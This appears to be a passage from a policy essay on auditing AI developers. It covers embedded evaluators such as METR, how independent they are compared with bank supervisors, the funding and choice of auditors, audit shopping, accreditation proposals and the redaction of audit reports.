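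OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

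Embedded evaluators can observe things that visiting auditors would miss. A visiting auditor sees the training records the developer prepared for the visit. An evaluator who works at the company for months might hear that engineers skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, and could then ask for the records of that test. This kind of access is best for checking claims about compliance, because it reveals what people did as well as what they wrote down.

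SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

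METR later found that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, which is evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions. But METR still lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because Anthropic could end its access, whereas a bank can't remove a supervisor for asking too many questions. Embedded evaluators would need a legal right to stay to be as independent as bank supervisors.

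### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It took no payment for either assessment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation alone. It couldn't have bought the computing elsewhere, because OpenAI's confidential transcripts had to stay on OpenAI's systems. In such cases the law could require the developer to provide the computing, so that the evaluator doesn't have to ask for it as a favour.

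Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays. Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, the company picks its own auditor. In the EU, a medical device manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. Suppose a flawed system has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. If its developer can commission five independent audits and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. A public register in which auditors record every audit before they start would reveal the selective publication, because four of the five audits would have no published result.

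Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited or auditing a former employer. They recommend that a non-profit body oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation for poor work. It would resemble the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, also asks who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it could gain business if accreditation became compulsory.

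Before an audit report is published, the developer has good reason to remove details that would help a thief or a competitor, but it shouldn't be able to remove the auditor's conclusions. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions partly solves this problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. Someone with power over the company could then check whether the published version is a fair summary.

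Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Both groups can audit the same system. For example, METR could examine a model's training inside the company while fifty hospitals each tested their own dosing assistants and published the results. If the hospitals kept finding an error that the embedded evaluators had missed, the evaluators would know what to look for in the training data. The hospitals would need contracts that let them publish without the supplier's permission.
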